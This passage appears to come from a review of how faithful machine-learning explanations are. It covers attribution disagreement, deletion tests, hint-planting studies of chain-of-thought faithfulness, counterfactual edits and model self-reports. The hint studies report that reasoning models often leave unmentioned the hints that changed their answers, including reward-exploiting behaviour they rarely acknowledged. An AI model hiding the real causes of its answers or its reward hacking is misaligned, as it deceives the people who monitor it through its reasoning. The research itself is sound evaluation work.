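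*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examines sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into features that people can often name. In many settings, the usual quality scores were similar for trained language models and ones with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons* also proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. They would specify which questions the explanation must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty, and which rival hypotheses about the network the evidence rules out. These rivals include a network with random weights, a partly trained network, and a network in which only one block has lost its training.

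Sometimes several explanations fit equally well, and more data does not help. The paper's example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and returns 1 if either node is 1. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" are equally accurate and equally short explanations. An analyst can settle the question by fixing one node at 0 while leaving the other in place. The output stays correct whichever node is fixed, which shows that either node is sufficient, as in the OR lending rule. When no experiment can settle the question, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits.

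The comparison with random networks, which the paper calls a low bar, takes little effort and would have prevented some false discoveries, so there is little excuse for omitting it. The wider proposal leaves more to judgment, because a researcher can still choose questions that favor a preferred explanation. The paper requires only that the researcher state this choice, and it exempts exploratory work and studies of what users understand.

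### When attribution methods disagree

Two attribution methods applied to the same decision often produce different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

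Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a classifier of news articles, they listed each method's 11 most important words, and most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of these words at the same rank. On the COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement also depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on image patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

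Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For a loan applicant with z1 = −0.2 and z2 = 1.5, the gradient of the log-odds is 1.2 for income and −0.8 for debt, so income ranks first. Integrated gradients, with the average applicant as the baseline, gives −0.24 for income and −1.2 for debt, so debt ranks first. Both results are exact, but the gradient describes the effect of small changes, while integrated gradients describes the difference from the average applicant. Krishna and colleagues' results on the COMPAS data fit this pattern, with gradients consistently agreeing with SmoothGrad and disagreeing with integrated gradients.

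*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the COMPAS comparison and attributes the disagreement mainly to how each method measures an effect, not to differences in quality. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties the analyst prefers. That is true in the loan example, but it understates the problem in practice. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they would resolve conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or gave no way of deciding. Someone who does not know what each method measures cannot tell whether two explanations differ because the methods measure different things or because one is wrong. Agreement does not show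 that the methods are right either, since both can miss the same thing. For example, SHAP and an equally weighted LIME both gave 0.5 and 0.5 for the AND rule and for the OR rule, so neither distinguished the two rules.

### Deletion tests

Researchers also test an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and checking the output. Two measures are common. If p(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class, then

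comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without the top features)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(the top features alone)

Removing the features that matter should lower the probability a lot, so a good explanation has high comprehensiveness. Keeping only those features should nearly preserve the prediction, so sufficiency should be close to 0, despite its name.

For the refused applicant with z1 = −1 and z2 = 0.5, the probability of refusal is 0.75. Suppose the attribution ranks income first. Replacing income with the average gives log-odds of approval of 0.1 and a refusal probability of 0.475, so comprehensiveness is about 0.28. Keeping income and replacing debt with the average gives log-odds of −0.7 and a refusal probability of 0.67, so sufficiency is about 0.08. An attribution that ranked debt first would have a comprehensiveness of about 0.08 and a sufficiency of about 0.28, which is worse on both measures.

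Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict when either of two features is enough to produce the same decision. Under the OR lending rule, an applicant with a guarantor and collateral would get the loan with either one alone. An explanation that cites only the guarantor has perfect sufficiency, because the guarantor alone secures the loan. Its comprehensiveness is 0, because removing the guarantor doesn't change the decision. Both scores are correct, and the analyst needs both to find out that the applicant would also qualify without the guarantor.

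A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike the training data. If the highlighted words in a film review are "thin" and "plot", the sufficiency test feeds the classifier a two-word review. In an image test, the classifier might receive a photograph with gray holes. The output may change because the features mattered or because the input is strange, and the measure does not distinguish between these causes. Lei and colleagues' rationale extractor avoids this problem because its encoder was trained on such fragments.

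One response is to delete the top features from all the training data and retrain the model. Krishna and colleagues point out that people often explain models they have no access to and so cannot retrain. Retraining also produces a different model, which may have learned to rely on the remaining features. Hiding words during training, as was done for Steerling-8B, the model from Madsen and colleagues, avoids the problem, but only for models trained this way.

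A deletion test also favors methods that replace features the same way it does, as the LendingClub experiment favored interventional Shapley values. This bias may help explain why, as Sarpong and Commey report, evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### Planting a hint

Deleting words from the input can test an explanation that gives each word a score. A natural-language explanation has no such scores, so researchers add something to the input instead. They ask a language model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, and look for cases in which the model switches to that answer when given the hint. The hint probably caused the switch, so they check whether the model's explanation or chain of thought mentions it.

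Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that their prompts contained biases, such as an answer credited to an authority or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. These biases systematically changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought. Those models wrote out their reasoning because a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to produce long chains of thought before answering, which raised hopes that the chains of thought would be more reliable.

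Anthropic tested two such models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Anthropic also found that when further training led models to exploit hints more often for reward, they still mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that somebody had obtained it by breaking into the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the suggested wrong answer. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that 69.7% of the chains of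 thought in these cases acknowledged the hint.

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5%. A model that mentions one influence therefore may not mention another.

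DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a looser definition of acknowledgment account for the difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), he examines how much the judging alone matters. He ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. One searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested". Another does the same and passes the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The percentages they classed as faithful include:

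| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models on the panel's verdicts and seventh on Claude Sonnet 4's. For the professor hint, the panel accepted 883 chains of thought that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 2 that the panel rejected. Most of the 883 probably mention the professor without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason. A mention might be enough for someone who wants to know whether a human reader would notice the hint, but it should not be enough for someone who wants to know whether the text gives the real reason. Young concludes that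 rates from studies with different classifiers are not comparable, so Anthropic's 39% and his own 74.8% do not show that DeepSeek-R1 improved.

Most users read the final answer and not the chain of thought, and acknowledgments of the hint are much less common in final answers. In a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and leave out most of the reasoning.

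Another weakness of the design is that Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, and counted every switch to the suggested answer as caused by the hint. Some models might have switched anyway, because even a small change in a prompt can alter an answer. Repeating each version many times would show how often that happens.

### Editing the input and measuring the effect

Most influences on ordinary answers, unlike a hint that the tester chooses, are neither conspicuous nor known in advance. In a counterfactual-edit test, the tester makes small changes to the input, such as inserting an adjective, and looks for changes that alter the model's decision. The explanation of the new decision fails if it does not mention the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues used such tests on generated explanations in 2023.

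*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a behavior that nobody planted. Its program, CHIVE, runs a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model picks out a surprising behavior, proposes causes, and runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs.

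The language model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds its second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" may have misled it. If so, the error should disappear with neutral names, and when CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the error. Other pairs of names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it. Ordinary users' prompts contain causes that a tester probably wouldn't think to plant. In another case, a model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, it wrote a comedy.

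Karvonen and colleagues keep the experiments separate from the explanation that CHIVE writes about them. They expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they score only statements about single edits. A statement that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15 points. They also exclude edits that change several things at once, and unstable behavior, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording.

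They cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts as evidence that hints are too easy a test. A method in that study gained 35 points in experiments with hints but only 2 on a more general set of benchmark questions. For their own training, they instead used CHIVE's experiments to teach models to predict whether a given edit would change their behavior. The trained models also did better on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. A model can therefore get better at predicting whether an edit would change its answer without getting much better at naming the cause unprompted, which is what an applicant needs if they don't know which edit to ask about.

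Testers can also edit whole concepts instead of words, as Matton and colleagues did in 2025. They compare how much each concept affects the decisions with how often the explanations cite it. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications written as text. The tester rewrites each application several times, changing one concept in each version, and records the change in the approval rate. The figures here are invented:

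| Concept changed | Change in approval rate | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 points | 90% |
| Debt | 25 points | 70% |
| Length of employment | 2 points | 80% |
| District | 30 points | 0% |

If the explanations reflected the decisions, they would most often cite the concepts with large effects, but the correlation between the two columns is −0.16. The explanations overstate the role of employment, which has little effect on the decisions, and never mention the district, which has a large effect. A test based on a single hint would catch at most one of these failures. But the result depends on the list of concepts. If the tester had left out the district, the correlation would have been 0.39, and the explanations would have looked moderately faithful.

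### The self-consistency objection

Tests that use planted hints or edits compare some of a model's outputs with others. The tester sees the explanation, the original answer and the answer after a change, but not the computation that produced them. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore argue that several such tests measure self-consistency, the agreement of a model's statements with its behavior, rather than faithfulness to its internal process.

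Of the two income models from earlier, A uses tax returns and B uses bank statements. Suppose both write "I refused because of the income on your tax return", and a tester changes the two figures together, as they would change for a real applicant. Both models reverse their decisions, so both explanations pass, but only A's is true. Changing the figures separately would show that B's is false. In a large network, however, a tester can't be sure of having separated every pair of causes. One part of the network could also make the decision while another predicts the model's behavior, in which case the explanations would be perfectly consistent with that behavior without being reports of how the model decided.

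The objection holds when an explanation passes a test, but it is much weaker when the explanation fails one. If a hint changed the answer and the explanation gives only other reasons, it has left out a cause, whatever happened inside the network.

The right test also depends on what the explanation claims. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behavior that experiments can test, explicitly not as a description of internal computation. "The names max and min caused the error" is such a claim, and renaming them is the right way to check it. Likewise, if an applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision, the right check is to raise the income and rerun the model. Consistency is the wrong standard only when someone presents the explanation as a record of the computation. Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarizes, defend a similarly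 limited use of chains of thought, which can be informative enough for monitoring a model even if they do not mirror its computation.

Some tests alter a model's chain of thought before it gives its final answer. Young describes how Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answers changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is ambiguous because the model may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake and recovered.

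The objection also applies to statistical accounts. A deletion test, too, compares a model's outputs on the original and changed inputs. If two different computations give the same output for every input, LIME and SHAP return the same numbers for both, apart from sampling error. Looking inside the network does not automatically settle the matter either, as the example with nodes A and B shows. Sun's thesis includes a framework for evaluating the faithfulness measures themselves, which is sensible because the measures agree so little.

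### What a failure or a pass establishes

When an attribution fails a randomization test, the fault is in the formula that computes it. Anyone can inspect that formula, work out why the result did not depend on the weights, and use another method for that task. The failure of guided backpropagation on single-object images is therefore evidence about every map the method produces in the same circumstances. Deletion tests are harder to interpret, because a poor result could come from either the attribution or the unnatural input that deletion creates.

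When a chain of thought omits a hint, there is no formula to inspect. Each omission is a failure of one response, and how often it happens across many responses depends on the model, the kind of hint and the judge. A reader with only one explanation cannot tell from a rate of 70% whether that explanation belongs to the other 30%. Even when an explanation omits the hint, the rest of it may still be true, like the loan letter's clause about income. Text typically fails by omission because it is selective, whereas an attribution gives every feature a number, so its errors tend to be in the size of the number or in how the reader interprets it.

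A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because an explanation can pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with a network's weights and prints the results as contributions. Its output changes completely when the weights do, so it passes the randomization test even though the numbers are meaningless. A language model that mentioned every hint in its prompt would score 100% on the usual measure, even if it cited hints that had no effect. To detect this, testers also have to check cases where the hint did not change the answer. Some researchers train models to acknowledge a hint only when it made a difference.

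A test also covers only the changes the tester tried. Explanations that pass tests on income, debt and employment may still omit the district's influence. Passing is even weaker evidence when a model's owner wants to hide something, because developers can deliberately alter a model so that explanation methods give misleading results.

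## Experiments that compare both kinds on the same model

To learn which kind of explanation does better, researchers need to test both on the same decisions. This requires a model that can write about itself as well as answer queries, usually a language model. They also need a standard for judging both explanations. A rule they trained into the model themselves is a good candidate, because they know what it is.

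### Asking a model for its decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained such rules into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two language models from OpenAI. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth always chose between two condos, for example, and Thor between two refrigerators. The options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

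score = ω₁·o₁ + ω₂·o₂ + ω₃·o₃ + ω₄·o₄ + ω₅·o₅

Here ωᵢ is the character's weight for attribute i, and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. The researchers then fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The training examples contained the options and the choices but never the weights. A character such as Macbeth was as likely to favor low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense about condos to guess the weights.

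For the statistical account, the researchers next had each fine-tuned model make 50 new choices for every character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The regression is the same type of formula as the loan model, and its inputs are the differences between the two options. Its five coefficients estimate the weights the language model was using. Across all characters and attributes, the estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the rules.

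The researchers collected self-reports by giving each model another pair of options and asking it to report, without stating its choice, how heavily it had weighed each attribute on a scale from −100 to 100. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. Choices and reports never appeared in the same conversation, so a model could not infer its weights from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the regression's estimates at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights (.54 squared).

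As a control, the original models answered the same questions without fine-tuning. Their reports correlated at only .10 and −.01 with the weights of the fine-tuned models, so general knowledge of what buyers like explains almost none of the accuracy of the fine-tuned models' reports. Unlike the invented loan letter, GPT-4o's reports contained information about the model that made the decisions.

But they did so in favorable conditions. The question named all five attributes, and the model only had to put a number on each. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the experiments with planted hints instead test whether a model mentions an influence unprompted. A lender's model that could state the weight of the applicant's district when asked might still leave the district out of its letter.

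### The regression as the standard

The researchers scored the self-reports by their agreement with the regression, so no self-report could score as more accurate than the regression. This is fair for the trained-in rules, because they are weighted sums, which logistic regression is designed to recover. But any error in the regression counts against the self-reports, and fifty choices are not many for estimating five weights. Neither the regression nor the language model could recover the absolute sizes of the weights from the choices, because halving all five (turning 80 and −40 into 40 and −20, for example) would leave every choice unchanged. Part of the gap between .54 and a perfect 1 may therefore have nothing to do with the quality of the self-reports.

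The regression is a less reliable standard when nobody knows what form the rule takes. Suppose a language model picks whichever breakfast cereal is closer to 10 grams of sugar per serving, and the options are spread evenly from 0 to 20 grams. More sugar helps as often as it hurts, so the regression would give sugar a weight near 0, even though sugar alone decides the choice. A self-reported weight of 0 would count as accurate and one of 90 as badly wrong. The sentence "I look for about 10 grams of sugar" would describe the rule better than either number, but the required format doesn't allow it.

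An auditor who can submit 50 pairs of options has little reason to rely on the self-report for choices like Macbeth's, since the regression is more accurate and does not require trusting the model's description of itself. Self-reports would be more useful for decisions that aren't simple comparisons of five numbers, but the auditor may have no regression to check those reports against. To trust them, the auditor would need evidence that accuracy on checkable decisions carries over to others.

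### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and colleagues tested a limited version of this. They fine-tuned the models a second time, on questions about the weights of 50 characters with the correct answers, and then asked about the other 50. They then swapped the two halves and repeated the test. The correlation between the models' reported weights and the regression weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, they cite about .80 as the highest correlation found between people's reported weights and the weights behind their choices.

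The "correct answers" in this training were the weights that the researchers had drawn, although the models had learned slightly different ones. The researchers chose the drawn weights because the differences probably reflected common sense, such as a leftover preference for larger condos, and they did not want the models to improve merely by learning to report common sense. Using the drawn weights also kept an attribution method's errors out of the training.

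The next test used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, whose preferences nobody had trained into the models. The models had to infer what each character would like. The researchers estimated the weights from 100 choices per character and again asked for reports. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. That training had not covered any of these characters, so its benefit extended beyond the rules that the researchers had installed.

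It is less clear what the models had learned. They may have become better at detecting what drives their choices, or they may only have learned how to use the scale. The models were asked how "heavily" they weighed each dimension, but the regression gives a dimension a negative weight if the model prefers less of it. A model that prefers quiet vacuum cleaners might report +60 for noise, meaning that noise mattered a lot, and this would be scored as a serious error. Examples with correct negative weights would fix such mistakes for every character, old or new, without giving the model better access to its own workings.

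General knowledge is also harder to rule out here than in the first experiment. If GPT-4o chooses Jean Valjean's cereal from a common idea of what a poor man in nineteenth-century France would eat, another model with the same idea could state the weights equally well. Binder and colleagues (2024), whose work Plunkett and colleagues build on, made this kind of comparison and found that fine-tuned models predicted their own outputs better than other models could. A similar test here would ask GPT-4o-mini for GPT-4o's weights and check whether it reports them as accurately as GPT-4o does.

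Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices might also have trained the model to give matching reports without examining anything, so they do not claim to have shown introspection. They also tested only choices between options with several attributes. Karvonen and colleagues' mixed results with open-ended explanations suggest that this restriction matters. In both studies, the clear gains came when the researcher had already named the factor.

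### Predicting a model's next answer

Few models contain a rule that researchers put there, so comparing explanations for ordinary models requires another standard. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used simulatability. The study drew 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage, from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some the passages do not answer. Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) answered both questions in each pair. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the second answer from the two questions and the first answer, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

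There were six types of explanation. Three used a method based on Shapley values to find the sentence or word in the passage that most influenced the first answer, then presented it in a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" followed by the sentence. For the fourth, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same material in fluent prose. For the last two, the answering model wrote its own explanation, either after the answer or as a chain of thought before it. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often GPT-5-mini exactly predicted the model's second answer.

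| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Text written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Neither kind of explanation was better in every case. Chains of thought helped the predictor most, but a sentence picked by the attribution method helped far more than text the models wrote after answering. One example helps explain the results for single words. For a question about who patented an engine in 1805, the template reported that the most important word was "Arthur", which gives the predictor almost no useful information.

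Two other rows suggest that the score depends heavily on the predictor. The combined template adds the most influential word to the top sentence used in the first template, and this addition cut the gain for Llama-3 almost in half. The rewrite gave nearly the same information in better English but lost most of the gain. In the engine example, the original sentence also mentions that in 1804 Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling. The rewrite kept only the patent, so it could not have been used to answer a second question about the invention.

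Changing the predictor also had a large effect. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama-3 test with DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-5-mini, the gain from chains of thought fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points, but the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9. With that sentence as the explanation, the two predictors gave the same prediction only 29% of the time. The advantage of chains of thought therefore held with both predictors, but the size of the sentences' advantage over other templates depended on which predictor was used.

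### Information about the task and information about the model

The gains may also come from what the explanations reveal about the passage rather than about the model. Hong and Roth's formal definition of the test gives the predictor the passage, but their published prompts contain only the questions, the first answer and, where there is one, the explanation. In one example, the second question asked for the founding date of the "Office of Eastern Medicine". GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890 when it was given no explanation. When it was given the chain of thought, which stated that the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable.

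That does improve prediction, but the useful information is about the passage rather than the model. Similarly, if someone had to predict a lender's decision about a second applicant without seeing the application, an explanation that happened to quote that applicant's income would help. It would help just as much if a different lender were making the decision.

Hong and Roth checked for this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answer. Llama-3's chains of thought raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama-3 itself and by 18.2 on average for the other two models. Even this comparison makes chains of thought seem more specific to their model than they are, because Mistral's answers were harder to improve on with any model's chain of thought. It is fairer to hold the predicted model fixed and change whose reasoning the predictor reads:

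| Model whose answers are predicted | Gain from its own chain of thought | Average gain from the other two models' |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.0 | 20.9 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 22.3 | 21.0 |

On average, a model's own chain of thought added 21.5 points and another model's added 19.6, so about nine tenths of the gain was available from a model that had no part in the decision. On a second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, Mistral's chains of thought predicted Qwen2.5's answers slightly better than Qwen2.5's own did (a gain of 24.9 against 24.0). Hong and Roth agree that information about the task dominates, and they describe the model-specific part as secondary but not negligible.

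Some of the improvement from the attributed sentences probably also comes from the passage itself. Randomly chosen sentences improved the predictions for Llama-3 by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the most influential one, so the attribution method contributed something. But the sentence that most influences an answer will often contain it, and many unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble answerable ones, so the chosen sentence may be relevant to the second question for any reader. Swapping sentences between models, as Hong and Roth did with chains of thought, would show how much of the 16.9-point gain is specific to Llama-3.

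Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained a small language model to imitate the answers of each of the three models, with or without explanations as additional training material. The small model then answered new questions given the passage but no explanation. Training on the most influential sentences changed its score by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, so these sentences added nothing when the passage was available. Training on chains of thought added 15.3 points for Llama-3 but only 3.3 for Mistral, where text written after the answer did slightly better, at 4.3. Chains of thought evidently contain more than quotations from the passage. They might teach the small model to recognize a question that has no answer, which would again be partly information about the task.

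### Words chosen by the model and words chosen by attribution

The explanations in that study differed in length and form as well as in source. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) removed the first two differences by making both kinds of explanation lists of words from the input. They prompted language models to list the words that mattered most, and compared these lists with the words ranked highest by attention weights and by two gradient methods. One method, saliency, uses the gradient alone, and the other multiplies it by the input. The models classified sentence pairs from e-SNLI, checked claims from the FEVER dataset against evidence, and sorted short biographies into five medical professions. Annotators had marked the important words in each text, and both kinds of explanation could contain only as many words as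 the annotators had chosen.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked the selected words and counted how often the model's classification changed. At first it rarely did. On e-SNLI, even masking every word never changed the classifications of Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B labeled over 80% of the pairs "entailment", so its answer barely depended on the input and no selection of words could have explained it. Earlier studies had often excluded misclassified examples, which hides this problem. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that it may account for earlier findings that faithfulness varies greatly between models and tasks.

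They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, and on the biographies, which made the classifications depend more on the e-SNLI and FEVER texts. These are the percentages of e-SNLI classifications that changed when they masked the selected words in the fine-tuned models:

| Words masked | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
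| Ranked highest by saliency | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Ranked highest by gradient × input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The best attribution method beat the model's own list of words for all three models on all three tasks. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, masking random words changed more e-SNLI classifications than masking the words the model had listed. This may be partly because the models sometimes listed the wrong number of words or included words that were not in the text, and a list with fewer usable words masks less of the input. Such lists still serve users badly, but they reflect a failure to follow instructions as much as a failure to identify the words that influenced the classification.

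The last row of the table calls for more caution because it shows that a good score does not require information about the particular model, as with the chains of thought. The annotators had never encountered these models, yet the words they marked changed the classifications at least as often as the words chosen by any explanation method in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. Someone who knows only the task can do well on this test because the words that decide whether one sentence contradicts another affect any competent classifier. A score below that of random words is more informative, because knowledge of the task should be enough to do better.

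Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how well each selection agreed with the words that people had marked. They first concluded that the models' own lists agreed better with people, but in the revised version of the paper they give the advantage to attributions. For the revision, they added FEVER, changed the prompts, and extended the fine-tuning to ten passes through the data. Both FEVER and the fine-tuning shifted the results toward attributions. Before fine-tuning, the model's own list agreed best with people in four of six cases on e-SNLI and the biographies, but when FEVER was included, an attribution method was best in five of nine. After fine-tuning, an attribution method was best in seven of nine.

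Fine-tuning can improve gradient attributions because gradients are computed from the classification. As a model learns to classify by the relevant words, the gradients point to those words. The model's list of words comes from a separate prompt, so training on classification need not improve it. For Llama-3-8B on e-SNLI, agreement with people rose from 44.6 to 49.2 for gradient × input and fell from 43.1 to 30.0 for the model's list. Neither the conclusion from the model before fine-tuning nor the one from the model after it holds for language models in general. On the biographies, Llama-3-8B's list agreed with people much better than any attribution did, both before and after fine-tuning.

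Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached a more favorable view of models' self-explanations. Their tasks included film reviews in three languages, news articles that might contain signs of forced labor, and claims about climate change. They did not fine-tune the models, and for film reviews and news they asked for explanations only when the classification was correct. On English film reviews, agreement between the words selected by models and those selected by people was mostly moderate, with Cohen's kappa between 0.4 and 0.6. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) Agreement depended strongly on text length and task difficulty. For the climate claims, the three human annotators agreed with each other only at 0.36, so even a perfect explanation of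 a model could not match all of them.

In tests that altered the selected words, Brandl and Eberle found that the models' own selections were faithful, while attribution methods tended to highlight structural and formatting tokens. Those attributions may still be correct. Suppose a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no:" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1. Without that instruction, the model might write something else, and the probabilities might fall to 0.009 for "yes" and 0.001 for "no". The instruction then accounts for nearly all of the probability of "yes", so highlighting it is correct. But "yes" is nine times as likely as "no" with or without the instruction, so the instruction doesn't explain why the model chose "yes" over "no". Attributions computed for the ratio of the two probabilities would address that question. This means choosing a comparison,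 as the refused loan applicant had to.

The two studies used different models, attribution methods and texts, so they don't directly contradict each other. Fine-tuning may account for some of the difference, since a model trained on thousands of labeled examples relies less on the prompt's formatting to produce a label. Brandl and Eberle report that Huang and colleagues' 2023 study of ChatGPT found no method clearly more faithful than the others on film reviews. A developer who has fine-tuned a classifier has good reason to prefer gradients to the model's own list of words, but the evidence does not favor either for a general-purpose model working from a prompt.

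### Comparison with an outside linear model

Outsiders cannot access the gradients of many commercial language models, but they can train a simple classifier on the same task and compare its coefficients with the language model's explanations. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, did this with DeepSeek-R1, which classified and explained 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news articles and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. The simple classifiers were linear, including a logistic regression, and received the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. For each text, Patil multiplied each word's frequency score by its coefficient to list the words that supported the linear classifier's decision and those that counted against it, then checked which of them DeepSeek-R1's explanation mentioned.

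When DeepSeek-R1 classified a news article correctly, its explanation mentioned on average 53% of the top five supporting words and 15% of the top five opposing words. When the model was wrong, the figures were 47% and 25%. The same pattern appeared in the other two datasets and with a second type of linear classifier. Patil calls this support-contra asymmetry and takes it as a sign that the explanations reflect predictive evidence in the text and are not purely after-the-fact narrative.

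The asymmetry does not establish that much, because explanations written entirely after the fact could produce it too. For example, an article about a football club selling shares belongs in the "business" category. The linear classifier gets it right, with "shares" as a supporting word and "club" as an opposing one. If DeepSeek-R1 chooses "sports" and explains that the article is about a club, its explanation fits its answer, but Patil's measure records a mention of opposing evidence. A program that received only the article and the label "sports", and then picked out the sporting words, would score the same. The loan-letter generator works this way.

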